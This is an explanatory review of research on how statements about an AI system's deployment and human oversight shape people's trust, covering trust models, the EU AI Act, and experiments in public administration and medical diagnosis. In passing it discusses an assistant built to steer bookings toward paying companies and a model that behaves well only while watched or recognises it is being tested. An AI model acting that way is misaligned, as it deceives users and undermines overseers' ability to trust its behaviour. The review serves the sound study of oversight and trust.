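# How telling people about an AI system's deployment and oversight affects their trust

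## What is disclosed, and what trust means when a system's aims cannot be checked

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often tell people who operates the system, what it is for, or whether a doctor or an auditor checks its results. Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science study how such statements affect people's trust and behaviour. The statements matter because readers can seldom check the system themselves. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, it is often impossible to find out why a system made a particular decision. The aims that its makers built into it are usually no easier to see from outside.

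A nurse photographs a patient's mole, software classifies it as harmless, and the clinic tells the patient in a leaflet that a dermatologist reviews every result. This is a *disclosure*, a statement to users or overseers about the deployment or oversight of an AI system. A disclosure may be false, or it may be true but omit what matters most. The leaflet would be accurate whether the dermatologist studied each photograph for two minutes or approved forty in quick succession. In both cases the dermatologist is a *human in the loop*, a person who reviews, approves or can change an AI output before it takes effect.

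### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to a system because one expects it to act well. If the leaflet makes the patient more willing to leave his health to the software, his trust has gone up. That attitude rests on a judgement, *perceived trustworthiness*, which is his view of the system's ability, good intentions and integrity, whether or not that view is accurate. *Reliance* is behaviour. The patient relies on the result when he goes home without asking for a second opinion, whether or not he has misgivings. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) treats the separation of judgement, attitude and behaviour as one of six principles for the field, because researchers have used the word "trust" for all three.

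This is why people's answers to a questionnaire can change while their behaviour doesn't. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, describe two thresholds. A person begins to trust a system once the good signs about it pass a threshold that depends on his general readiness to trust. He acts on that trust only when the good signs also pass a second threshold, which rises with the risks he sees and falls with the benefits. The leaflet might give the patient enough good signs to trust the system but not enough to act on that trust, because a missed melanoma can kill him. He would then report more trust and still book the second opinion.

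People can also rely on a system without trusting it. A patient whose only clinic uses the software has to rely on it, and time pressure or the example of other people can have the same effect. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural preprint whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their own judgements to about the same extent after advice from either. The questionnaires are also part of the problem. Schlicker and colleagues point out that one widely used scale mixes items on the system's integrity, trust itself and familiarity with the system, so a change in the total score could come from any of these.

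Neither more trust nor more reliance is good in itself. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Suppose the software is right about 90 moles in 100. A nurse who accepts all 100 results scores 90 per cent, but she has accepted all ten errors and shown no ability to tell good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure that ability. The stricter ones record a person's own answer, show the AI's advice and then record the final answer. Researchers can then see how often people who started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer (relative AI reliance), and how often people who started out right kept their answer against wrong advice (relative self-reliance). Ratings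 of trust and confidence do not measure either ability.

Most patients have no first answer of their own to record, so experiments on people like them can rarely go this far. A more basic difficulty is that the clinic's leaflet is the same for all hundred moles, so it can't help anyone pick out the ten bad results. It may make people more willing to accept all of the system's results, which is an improvement if they had been rejecting good ones.

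### Deployment context and oversight conditions

Disclosures fall into two groups. Some describe the *deployment context*: who runs the system, for what purpose, in whose interest, with what authority, and whether the use is a test or real. One example is "Your insurer provides this symptom checker to reduce the cost of claims." A patient would have reason to read the checker's advice differently if a patients' charity provided it. Other disclosures describe the *oversight conditions*, the arrangements for watching and correcting the system: human review, monitoring, audit, certification, and the power to override it. Examples include the dermatologist on the leaflet and a *certification label*, a mark showing that a third party has audited the system against stated criteria.

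*Announced monitoring* is monitoring that the watched party, whether an employee or an AI model, knows about before it acts. A related term in AI testing, *evaluation awareness*, means a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. A report that a model recognised a test is relevant to how far the model's supervisors can trust the result.

Statements of both kinds go beyond the bare notice that AI is involved, though that notice alone can change behaviour. Irlenbusch's survey of economic experiments in *Human Trust in AI* (2026) describes a field experiment on a truck-sharing platform, where drivers' response rates fell by 11% when a voice chatbot identified itself as AI at the start of the call. But drivers did not learn from this disclosure whether the chatbot's offers were sound. Irlenbusch judges any kind of transparency by whether it improves the match between trust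 and trustworthiness, and a rise or fall in trust does not show this by itself.

### How a cue becomes a judgement

Schlicker and colleagues developed the Trustworthiness Assessment Model to explain how people form opinions about systems they cannot inspect. The model draws on older psychological work on how people judge one another's character. For example, we cannot observe extraversion directly, so we infer it from signs such as bright clothes and a lot of talking.

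The model starts with *actual trustworthiness*, the degree to which a system's characteristics meet a particular person's standards for a particular task at a particular time. Nobody observes it directly, and it differs from person to person even when the software is identical. For example, two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, may both want melanomas classified with 90% accuracy. A system that reaches 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin is trustworthy for the first patient but not for the second.

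People do observe *cues*. Some, which Schlicker and colleagues call primary cues, come straight from the system, such as its outputs, its speed or the look of its interface. Secondary cues, such as a colleague's recommendation, a manual or a certification label, come from somebody who has already formed a view of the system. A clinic's statement about its dermatologist is much like a secondary cue, because the patient takes the clinic's word for something he has not seen.

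The person uses the cues to judge the system, as if filling in a checklist of requirements. They tick the requirements they think the system meets, cross those they think it fails, and leave the rest empty because they do not know. Every box is empty before they hear anything about the system, and a few usually stay empty. Their judgement is accurate when the finished list matches the one a perfect assessment would have produced.

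Errors can enter at four points, and the leaflet shows how.

- **Relevance.** A cue may have little to do with actual trustworthiness. A popular brand is a weak cue and a human-like manner can be an empty one, since a designer can give it to any system. The dermatologist's review is a strong cue if she catches mistakes and close to worthless if she approves everything.
- **Availability.** The facts that would settle the matter may be out of reach. The patient would need to know how often the dermatologist overrules the software and how often she is right to, and the leaflet gives neither figure.
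- **Detection.** He may never read the leaflet, or may read it too anxiously to take it in.
- **Utilisation.** He may read it and draw the wrong conclusion, for instance that the dermatologist makes a fresh diagnosis when she only confirms the software's.

Anyone who relies on a secondary cue is trusting its source as well as the system. The cue can be fraudulent, like the data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, or mistaken. It can also be incomplete. A designer might report a system's overall accuracy to a certifier but omit its recall, the share of real cases that it finds, and the certifier's label would then not account for recall. The source also applies its own standards. An auditor who takes fairness to mean equal treatment can certify a system as fair when the person reading the certificate defines fairness differently.

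Schlicker and colleagues also distinguish an *accurate* assessment from a *justified* one. If the dermatologist stopped reviewing results last month and the clinic never changed the leaflet, a patient who still counts on her has made a justified but inaccurate judgement. The cue he needed was not available, so the remedy is to supply better cues rather than blame him for misplaced trust.

The model is conceptual and is not based on an experiment of its own. The researchers who proposed it leave open how people weigh one cue against another, but suspect that the process is complicated and depends on the order of the cues. The model is therefore useful for locating a mistake, but it cannot predict how much a given sentence will change a given reader's trust.

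### Competence, alignment and the developer

A clinic can test a system's ability by comparing its classifications with biopsies, but the system's aims are harder to check. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue that trust in an assistant needs support for both its competence, meaning its ability to do what it is supposed to do, and its alignment with the user's values and interests. They extend both demands to the developer, who needs the skill to build a capable assistant and the skill, motives and commitments to build an aligned one. They call trust *justified* when it is well founded on the evidence the user has.

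In their best example, a user thinks of an assistant as something like a friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes, but the assistant is designed to be more likely to choose flights and hotels from companies that have paid for privileged access. The assistant may be working correctly and getting every flight and date right. The failure is one of alignment, and it lies with the developer, whose commercial interest differs from the user's. The user lacks a disclosure about the deployment context. Misalignment can also be accidental, as when developers train a medical assistant on a forum where laypeople swap advice, and it then gives convincing but unsafe answers.

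Some philosophers argue that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, because trust involves expectations about another's motives and commitments, and a machine has none. Manzini and colleagues agree that machines lack these, but reply that people may still trust an AI system in a derived sense, by trusting those who built or verified it. They also point out that people face real uncertainty about what the system will do. Everett and colleagues add that people do treat AI systems as things one can trust, whether or not the philosophers are right. The choice of word matters little for the study of disclosures, but the distinction between trust and reliance is useful because it introduces a third attitude that fits oversight rather well.

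This is *confidence*, or "assured reliance". A hospital patient usually knows nothing about the motives of the people treating him, but he relies on them because of licensing, professional norms and the law. Such evidence reduces the need for trust. A true, checkable statement about the oversight of medical software is evidence of the same kind, because it gives the patient grounds to rely on the result without forming any opinion about the aims of the software or its maker.

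Manzini and colleagues want such evidence from three places: the design of the assistant, the practices of its developer, and third parties such as auditors and regulators. Design is not enough because developers cannot foresee every use. Company practices are not enough because companies have commercial goals and hold most of the information. They worked at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so when they argue that good documentation can largely replace direct trust in developers, they do so as employees of a developer. They qualify this view by adding that the documents have to reach the public in a form it can use, and that companies can gain reputation at once by signing up to commitments and often suffer little when they break them.

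### Two reasons to expect better results

Suppose the leaflet leads the patient to expect a better diagnosis. He might have reasoned that the dermatologist will catch the software's errors, or he might have concluded, perhaps without noticing, that the software itself is well-meaning and carefully made. These thoughts lead to different kinds of trust. Everett and colleagues distinguish *performance trust*, which concerns whether a system works, from *moral trust*, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere.

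Only the thought about errors follows directly from what the clinic wrote, and even that one has conditions. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct results that she changes for the worse. The error rate that reaches patients is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The leaflet can be true both in a clinic where review reduces errors and in one where it adds them. In an invented example, the first clinic's software is wrong 10% of the time, and the reviewer corrects half of its errors but wrongly changes 2% of its correct results, which lowers the error rate to 6.8%. The second clinic's software is wrong only 5% of the time, and the reviewer corrects a fifth of its errors and wrongly changes the same 2% of correct results, which raises the error rate to 5.9%.

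Experiments have found that human oversight can make an AI system's decisions worse or better. Irlenbusch describes a study of teacher screening in Ghana in which full automation did better than human evaluators with AI assistance, because the evaluators ignored the recommendations and returned to their own idiosyncratic grading. In a study of lending, by contrast, people improved loan evaluations by correcting bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information. Irlenbusch concludes that oversight corrects errors only when the overseers have relevant information that the system lacks, an incentive to use it and the authority to challenge the result. Some legal scholars go further and argue that promising a human overseer leads people to trust a system more than the oversight justifies.

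The inference to good aims is much weaker, because a dermatologist at the end of the process does not change what the software's makers built it to favour. A clinic that pays for a specialist may also be careful about which software it buys, but it might equally have hired her because the software is unreliable. Good behaviour while someone is watching does not by itself show how the system would behave unwatched.

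A reviewer can learn about a system's aims by looking for their effects. Someone who checks the holiday assistant's bookings only for correct names and dates would approve every hotel that had paid to be chosen, but someone who compared each booking with the alternatives the user never saw might notice the bias within a week. The conclusions people can draw from an oversight disclosure therefore depend on what the overseer examines, and a phrase like "a human reviews every result" leaves that out. If a study finds that people rate a system's benevolence or integrity higher after reading such a phrase, those people have concluded more than the phrase can support.

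### What the EU AI Act requires

European law regulates oversight and disclosure separately. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, amended the European Union's AI Act. It postponed the rules on oversight but left the dates for most of the disclosure rules unchanged.

Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

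Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the amended dates for the Act's high-risk duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Software that classifies moles would normally come under the later date. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

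The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Deployers must tell people when they expose them to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* (2026) notes that such text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control, so the law accepts oversight in place of disclosure in this case.

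Neither article obliges the clinic to tell its patient how well the dermatologist's review works. Article 14 covers what providers build for the overseer, and Article 50 is about whether people know that AI is present. The duty about automation bias may also be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act places the burden mainly on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For the dermatologist, context would include the number of photographs the clinic expects her to approve in a morning.

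## Government decisions: telling citizens that a human stays in the loop

People who pay tax or claim welfare benefits must rely on the decisions of a single agency, so researchers who study AI in government tend to measure attitudes rather than reliance. They describe a system to members of the public, vary what they say about the officials who work with it, and ask how much people trust the decision, the decision-maker or the government. The systems are usually imaginary, and the respondents have nothing at stake.

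### A nursing care plan in Japan

In a 2021 paper on public trust in AI, Naomi Aoki, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo, tested two things that an authority might communicate when it introduces an AI system. One was the purpose of using AI, and the other was an assurance that, in the words of the paper's title, "humans are still in the decision loop". Her online experiment concerned an AI decision aid that would help to draw up individual care plans in Japan's nursing care sector.

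Aoki expected both the assurance and the statement about purposes to make a difference, but only the assurance clearly did. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024), a review of research on trust in public-sector AI, reports that respondents given the assurance were more likely to place more trust in a plan prepared with AI than in one prepared without it. Aoki concluded that people had reservations about handing care planning over to AI entirely.

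She counted the people who preferred the AI-assisted plan, so her measure would miss a change if the assurance only reduced someone's distrust from strong to mild. The share who preferred that plan could rise while most people still preferred one made without AI. She also measured *initial trust*, the trust people have before they use a system. A family whose relative has lived with a bad care plan for six months might answer differently.

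The weak result for purposes is more surprising, because purpose is one of the three bases of trust in the theory Aoki used. According to that theory, trust in a machine depends on how well it performs, how it works, and what its designers intend towards the person who has to trust it. In an earlier experiment on government chatbots, Aoki had found that trust rose slightly when the government gave reasons for using them that directly benefited citizens, such as quicker and more uniform answers. One possible explanation is that readers learn little from an agency's account of its own purposes, because any agency will describe them favourably, whereas somebody could in principle check whether a human is involved.

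Other studies also find that people prefer human involvement, though they disagree about why. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, presented 2,100 people in Hungary with hypothetical decisions in medicine, hiring, transport and investment. Respondents found decisions with human involvement more trustworthy than automated ones in every field except investment. Doubts about the machine's ability may not be the main reason. In a study of forecasts of world events and criminal reoffending by Kennedy and colleagues (2022), described by Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, respondents gave algorithms' advice more weight than human experts' advice but still seemed to prefer that a trained human take some part in the decision.

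Human involvement may increase trust even if the human isn't present when the decision is made. In *In AI We Trust?* (2019), a study based on written scenarios, participants trusted an AI's decisions more if people had trained the AI than if automated methods had. When a human made the decision, it made no difference who had trained the AI. Training a model doesn't let someone catch its mistakes in later cases, so error-correction can't be the whole reason people want a human involved. One participant pointed out that the scientists might have trained the AI to be unfair and that outsiders would have no way to tell.

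### What people expect of the official

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examines what people think an official contributes to algorithmic decisions. Its example is a system that the city of Amsterdam had proposed for finding illegal holiday rentals. Neighbours or rental platforms report a suspicious address, and the AI helps officials decide which reports to pursue.

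The researchers first interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers and might one day receive a warning letter. Nineteen of them judged the decision-maker's ability by how much of the work the AI did alone. Most thought AI was good at sifting data, and eight thought civil servants could correct its errors, for example when a database was out of date. The interviewees also wanted to be able to argue their case to a human official, who could listen to their explanation and consider circumstances that the software had no field for. Twenty of the 21 judged integrity by how the system reached its conclusions. They wanted it to identify a rule that the owner had broken, and they objected to guesses based on what other owners had done.

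An online experiment with 223 participants in the Global North then tested whether these concerns would show up in ratings. Each participant read one of eight versions of the scenario. In half of the versions, a civil servant evaluated the AI's output and used her own judgement to decide whether to send a warning. In the other half, the AI's output led directly to a letter. The versions also differed in whether the AI applied rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used public records or camera footage.

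Only the civil servant's involvement made a clear difference, accounting for roughly 32% of the variation in ratings of the decision-maker's ability and 18% in ratings of benevolence. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average benevolence rating was −1.68 for the AI alone and −0.49 with the civil servant, so participants still did not see the decision-maker as benevolent. The type of model and the source of the data had no significant effect on perceived integrity, despite what the interviewees had said about both. In an unplanned analysis, Yurrita and colleagues found signs that the civil servant raised perceived integrity too. Participants who rated ability and integrity higher also tended to find the process fairer.

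Participants were rating the whole decision-maker, including the official, and an official can wish an owner well in a way that software cannot. The higher benevolence ratings therefore do not mean that participants thought the software had good aims.

The civil servant in the scenario had real authority over the outcome, which may have affected the ratings. Yurrita and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and a human who supervised the system, whether the human checked every decision or only those the AI was unsure about. A third, by Nagtegaal, found that perceived fairness improved for simple tasks when the human treated the AI's output as advice. People may therefore care whether the official decides or merely supervises, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the point. Yurrita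 and colleagues did not vary the official's training, caseload or record of catching errors, so the ratings cannot show whether people would distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one.

### When the official only signs

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a large British experiment that included officials who do their job badly. The researchers started from principal-agent theory, which political scientists use to study delegation. In this theory, a *principal*, such as a government, hands a task to an *agent* that it cannot fully watch or control. The researchers argued that delegating to AI creates three problems in particular. People may be unable to understand how the AI decides (*assessability*), the state may lose the expertise it would need to take the task back (*dependency*), and citizens may have no practical way to challenge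 a decision (*contestability*).

The researchers registered their design in advance and recruited 1,198 people who resembled the British population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person read three short texts, one about tax returns, one about welfare claims and one about bail, and could not move on for 30 seconds. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions on each topic. In the human-only version, officials did the work slowly and sometimes made mistakes. In the AI version, a system did it faster, more cheaply or more consistently. The other three versions repeated the AI's benefits and added a paragraph on one of the three problems.

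After each text, respondents rated their trust in the government and their sense that people were losing control over important decisions, both from 1 to 7. With the human-only version, average trust was 3.21 and the average sense of lost control was 4.14. The other versions changed these averages by the following amounts.

| What respondents read | Trust, all topics | Trust, tax | Trust, welfare | Trust, bail | Lost control, all topics |
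|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with benefits | +0.51 | +0.41 | +0.67 | +0.38 | +0.36 |
| Benefits, then dependency | −0.51 | −0.55 | −0.24 | −0.57 | +1.29 |
| Benefits, then contestability | −0.45 | −0.57 | −0.20 | −0.41 | +1.22 |
| Benefits, then assessability | −0.55 | −0.65 | −0.40 | −0.51 | +1.29 |

The text describing AI with benefits raised trust in the government but made people feel less in control. The human-only text described delays and errors and the AI text described none, so the rise in trust may reflect the better service described as well as the use of AI.

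Wuttke and colleagues describe the harm from the three problems as consistent across topics, which is true of the sense of lost control. But in welfare, the drops in trust after the dependency and contestability texts were small enough to be due to chance, apparently because the benefits of AI impressed people more there than in the other topics. Compared with the text that mentioned only benefits, the contestability paragraph lowered trust by 0.87 points in welfare, 0.98 in tax and 0.79 in bail.

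Some of these paragraphs describe a human in the loop who contributes little or nothing. In the contestability text on tax, a human auditor must officially sign every assessment, but staff cuts have left auditors with so many that they approve most without reading them. The contestability text on welfare describes a similar situation, and in the dependency text on bail, judges follow the AI's risk scores without questioning them. For tax and bail, trust in the government ended up well below its level without AI, even though respondents had also read about the benefits.

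This suggests that a human signature reassures people because they assume there is some work behind it. But the same paragraphs also mention layoffs, costly appeals and, in the tax text, a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", so there is no way to tell how much of the drop came from the empty signature. None of the five versions described an AI with an effective human reviewer, or gave the plain assurance that Aoki had tested. Respondents were rating their trust in the government in general, rather than whether they would accept a particular tax bill.

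Their opinions on policy depended heavily on which text they had read. Of those who read the human-only text, 45.4% wanted the state to use more AI. Only 23% of those who read about a beneficial system wanted this, perhaps because that system already gave them what they wanted. In each group that read about one of the three problems, about two-thirds or more wanted less AI.

### Trust that the reviewer has not earned

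Several scholars of law and psychology object that an assurance of human review earns trust even when the reviewer adds nothing. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts Aoki's finding but warns that if the oversight does not work, the extra trust is misplaced and may harm the people who give it. He cites Green (2022), who surveyed oversight policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies assign to them.

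Laux argues that human oversight can fail because staff lack competence or have poor incentives. An agency usually brings in AI because it does a task better than the staff, and then asks the staff to spot its mistakes. They may defer to it too readily or overrule it when it is right. Staff may also have little incentive to check the AI's answers carefully. A benefits officer with a long queue has little time to form her own view, the work is dull, and approving the AI's answer is quicker than explaining why she rejected it.

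*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article by Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, finds strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to accept AI, but much weaker evidence that the human reduces its risks. Even a human with a purely symbolic role can increase acceptance by making the process feel familiar, much as the picture of a bank card does when someone pays with a phone. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt add that an organisation could exploit this by setting up ineffective oversight and still gaining trust, at least for a while.

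Neither Aoki nor Yurrita and colleagues compared good reviewers with useless ones, so their experiments do not directly demonstrate the objection, but it hardly needs demonstrating. Two benefits offices could send the same letter about human review even if an official reads every file in one and none in the other. A claimant who knows only the letter will trust both offices equally, so any trust the letter adds must be unearned in at least one of them.

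The British results suggest that the problem is missing information more than irrational faith in people. Respondents who learned that the official only signed did not keep trusting her. Real claimants would have to learn the same thing about the office handling their claims, and that office has little reason to tell them.

### What a reviewer does to the error rate

A human reviewer can also make decisions less accurate. Suppose software approves or refuses each of 1,000 welfare claims and gets 900 right. A careful reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors and wrongly reverses 3% of its correct decisions fixes 40 claims and introduces 27 new errors, raising accuracy from 90% to 91.3%. A hurried reviewer who corrects only 20% of the errors and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct decisions fixes 20 claims and introduces 45 new errors. Accuracy then falls to 87.5%, lower than if she had accepted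 every software decision without reading it.

Small rates of spoiling do so much damage because the software gives the reviewer nine correct decisions for every wrong one. With *e* again for the software's error rate, and *c* and *f* for the shares of wrong and right decisions that she changes, review improves accuracy only if

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

At 90% accuracy the right-hand side is 9, so a reviewer who spoils 3% of the correct decisions has to catch more than 27% of the errors to improve the results, and one who spoils 5% has to catch more than 45%. The required share rises as the software becomes more accurate. If the software gets 990 of 1,000 claims right, a reviewer who spoils 3% of those spoils about 30 correct decisions, which makes the results worse even if she catches all 10 errors.

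Langer and colleagues use a similar example, in which software diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80%. A doctor who always replaced the software's answer with her own would lower accuracy to 80%. To improve on the software, she has to recognise when it is wrong, and there is little reason to expect that she can when she is less accurate than it is. Langer and colleagues report that where AI outperforms human experts, human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate.

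An agency that tried to reassure people by publishing how often its officials overrule the software would give them little evidence of how careful those officials are. The careful reviewer changes 67 decisions in 1,000 and the hurried one changes 65, but about 60% of the careful reviewer's changes are right, compared with 31% of the hurried reviewer's. To find this out, the agency would have to establish the correct answer in a sample of cases, including many in which the official and the software agreed.

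The calculation counts all errors equally, but in welfare some do more harm than others. A family that wrongly loses its rent support suffers more than the agency does from one overpayment. If the hurried reviewer's 20 corrections save 20 families from eviction and most of her 45 mistakes are small overpayments, her work may be worth having despite the lower score.

### Explanation, appeal and accountability

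The usual reply to the objection is that people want more than accuracy from a human in the loop. Langer and colleagues make this reply, although they also raise the objection. Patients may expect a doctor to explain a diagnosis, to listen when they disagree, and to answer for it if it turns out badly. Langer and colleagues think the EU's AI Act focuses too narrowly on reducing risk and neglects these other roles. A claimant could likewise have good reason to prefer an office with an official in it, even if the official's first review never improved a decision.

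But an office can just as easily promise these benefits without providing them. An official cannot explain a refusal if the software gives her no reasons, and a claimant gains nothing by persuading someone who has no power to change the result. Langer and colleagues accept this, and count trust based on such false expectations as unwarranted too. The reply therefore adds ways an assurance could be justified, but the office still has to provide what people expect.

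Appeals can make a poor reviewer useful. Suppose, for illustration, that the hurried reviewer hears only appeals instead of reviewing every claim. Half of the 100 people with wrong decisions appeal, and so do 5% of the 900 people with correct ones, so she sees 50 wrong decisions and 45 correct ones. If she is no better at reviewing than before, she corrects 10 wrong decisions and overturns about 2 correct ones, and accuracy rises to about 90.8%. Appeals help because claimants know things about their own lives that neither she nor the software does, so those with wrong decisions are more likely to appeal.

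This depends on people being able to appeal. In the British experiment's text on tax, the AI handles the first objection, and a citizen has to file a lawsuit before a human will look at the case, which few people would do. Appeals also leave some errors uncorrected, because hardly anyone complains about a mistake in their own favour.

Laux distinguishes two kinds of human overseer. *First-degree* overseers take part in making a decision and can change the outcome, like the civil servant who decides whether to send a warning letter. *Second-degree* overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct a decision after it is made. An assurance that "a human is in the loop" could refer to either, so a claimant who expects an official to read her file before the decision may have only the right to complain afterwards.

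Whether human review is real or nominal can have legal consequences. Under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, people have a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. Laux notes the criticism that even nominal human involvement could be enough to exempt a decision from this rule. If so, an official who rubber-stamps a refusal may weaken the claimant's position. European data protection authorities have tried to close this gap by insisting that oversight be meaningful rather than a token gesture.

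Of the benefits of human review, accountability depends least on the reviewer's skill, since people can blame an official however well she did her job, and they seem ready to do so. According to *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, experiments have found that when a sentencing decision proves mistaken, people tend to blame a judge who took advice from an AI more than one who did not. This gives judges a reason to examine the advice carefully. It could also give them a reason to ignore good advice, or leave an overworked official to take the blame for a system she had no practical way to check.

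Laux proposes building distrust into institutions, as democracies do with elections and courts. Important decisions could require more than one reviewer, so that a single careless or corrupt person does less harm. Agencies could rotate their auditors to keep them from growing dependent on the companies they inspect, although rotation also means a loss of experience. He sees much merit in Green's proposal that a public body should have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing and support its plan for human oversight with evidence, from experiments if necessary. A benefits office that ran such an experiment would know its own values of *c* and *f* before promising anyone that a human was in the loop.

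## Medical diagnosis: telling patients about clinicians and regulators

Patients usually have more choice than taxpayers because they can go to another clinic, get a second opinion or ignore the advice. Medical researchers have therefore asked people to choose between AI services as well as rate them. In the United States, a patient might learn that a clinician will be present, that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the software, or that a hospital has certified it. These checks all cost money, so it is useful to know how much each one matters to patients.

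### Choosing between two visits

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. They visit a medical facility where a booth photographs the rash and an AI model gives an initial diagnosis. Respondents saw two versions of the visit side by side, picked one, and explained their choice in a sentence or less. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would trust each diagnosis. Each person compared six pairs, which makes 36,000 hypothetical visits in all.

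Researchers call this a *conjoint experiment*, which makes people give up one thing to get another. If researchers just asked whether accuracy, a doctor and official approval were important, most people would probably say yes to all three. In a conjoint experiment, they describe every option with the same list of attributes and set each attribute's value at random. This one had six attributes: the AI's performance, the data its developers had trained it on, whether a clinician was present, and whether the FDA, the Mayo Clinic or the local hospital had approved or certified the AI. One visit might offer a clinician and an AI that was better than a specialist but had no FDA approval. The other might offer no clinician and an FDA-approved AI that was only as good as a general practitioner.

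Because the values are random, visits with a clinician are no better on average in other respects than visits without one. If people choose them more often, the clinician must be the reason. The size of the difference is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE):

AMCE = P(chosen, with clinician) − P(chosen, without clinician),

where both probabilities are averages over all the combinations of the other attributes. For the clinician it was 0.184, or 18.4 percentage points. Since respondents had to choose one visit from each pair, the average visit had a 50% chance, so the result means that they chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without.

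Those percentages include pairs in which both visits had a clinician, or neither did. When only one visit had a clinician, respondents chose it about 68% of the time, assuming the values in the two visits were independent. In almost a third of such pairs, then, they chose the visit without a clinician because of something else about it.

| What the visit offered | Compared with | Change in the probability of choosing it |
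|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +0.325 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +0.248 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +0.191 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +0.184 |
| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | +0.119 |
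| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +0.111 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +0.111 |
| Local hospital certification | No local hospital certification | +0.078 |

The Mayo Clinic, a famous American medical centre, stood in for the national testing laboratories that the FDA and others have proposed. Its certificate had the same effect on choices as FDA approval, and both had a larger effect than a certificate from the local hospital. Ratings of trust followed almost the same pattern as the choices. The one notable exception was that performance equal to a general practitioner's raised trust more than a clinician's presence did, although the two had about the same effect on choice.

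### How far to believe the ranking

Performance comes first in the table partly because Bracic and colleagues compared better AIs with one worse than a general practitioner, which few people would want. If the worst AI had been as good as a general practitioner, the best one would have gained only 0.134 over it, and the clinician would have come first.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, describe the same difficulty in their review of 27 studies that used choices of this kind. In one study, the AI's accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% but the time it took ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes, which may have made speed look unimportant. The review still gives some support to the high rank of performance, since effectiveness was the most important attribute in 17 of the 30 medical applications the studies covered. Responsibility came first in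 two, and governance in one.

The figure for the clinician is also hard to interpret, because respondents learned only whether a clinician was "present during the visit". Bracic and colleagues used this to represent oversight. But a clinician can also examine the rash by hand, answer questions and calm a worried patient, and respondents may have wanted this help as much as a check on the AI. When they explained their first choice, 23% mentioned the clinician, and more than 100 people mentioned ease or comfort.

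An average effect can also hide large differences between situations. A clinician might matter a great deal to people when the AI is poor and very little when it beats specialists, but the AMCE averages the two. A reviewer is also most likely to do harm when the software is very accurate, as with the welfare claims. Because the figures are averages, readers cannot simply add the three for approval and certification to find their combined effect.

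Respondents were also told how well the AI performs, which real patients rarely know. If they had fully believed that it was better than a specialist, they would have learned little more about its accuracy from FDA approval. Approval still had an effect, so they may have doubted the performance claim or valued approval for another reason, such as having an authority to complain to. Patients who know nothing about the AI's performance might give more weight to approval or a clinician's involvement, because they would have to guess its quality from these. But they might never notice that the AI is approved if the only sign of it is a certificate on the clinic's wall.

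In Bracic and colleagues' study, some visits were described as using an AI trained on data from a disproportionately white, male and wealthy group. Respondents chose these visits about as often as visits with no information about the data. They may have assumed that the data were just as skewed when they were told nothing, or they may not have seen why skewed data would matter for a rash. It could matter a lot, because there is evidence that diagnostic accuracy differs between skin tones.

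### A doctor's review that earned no extra trust

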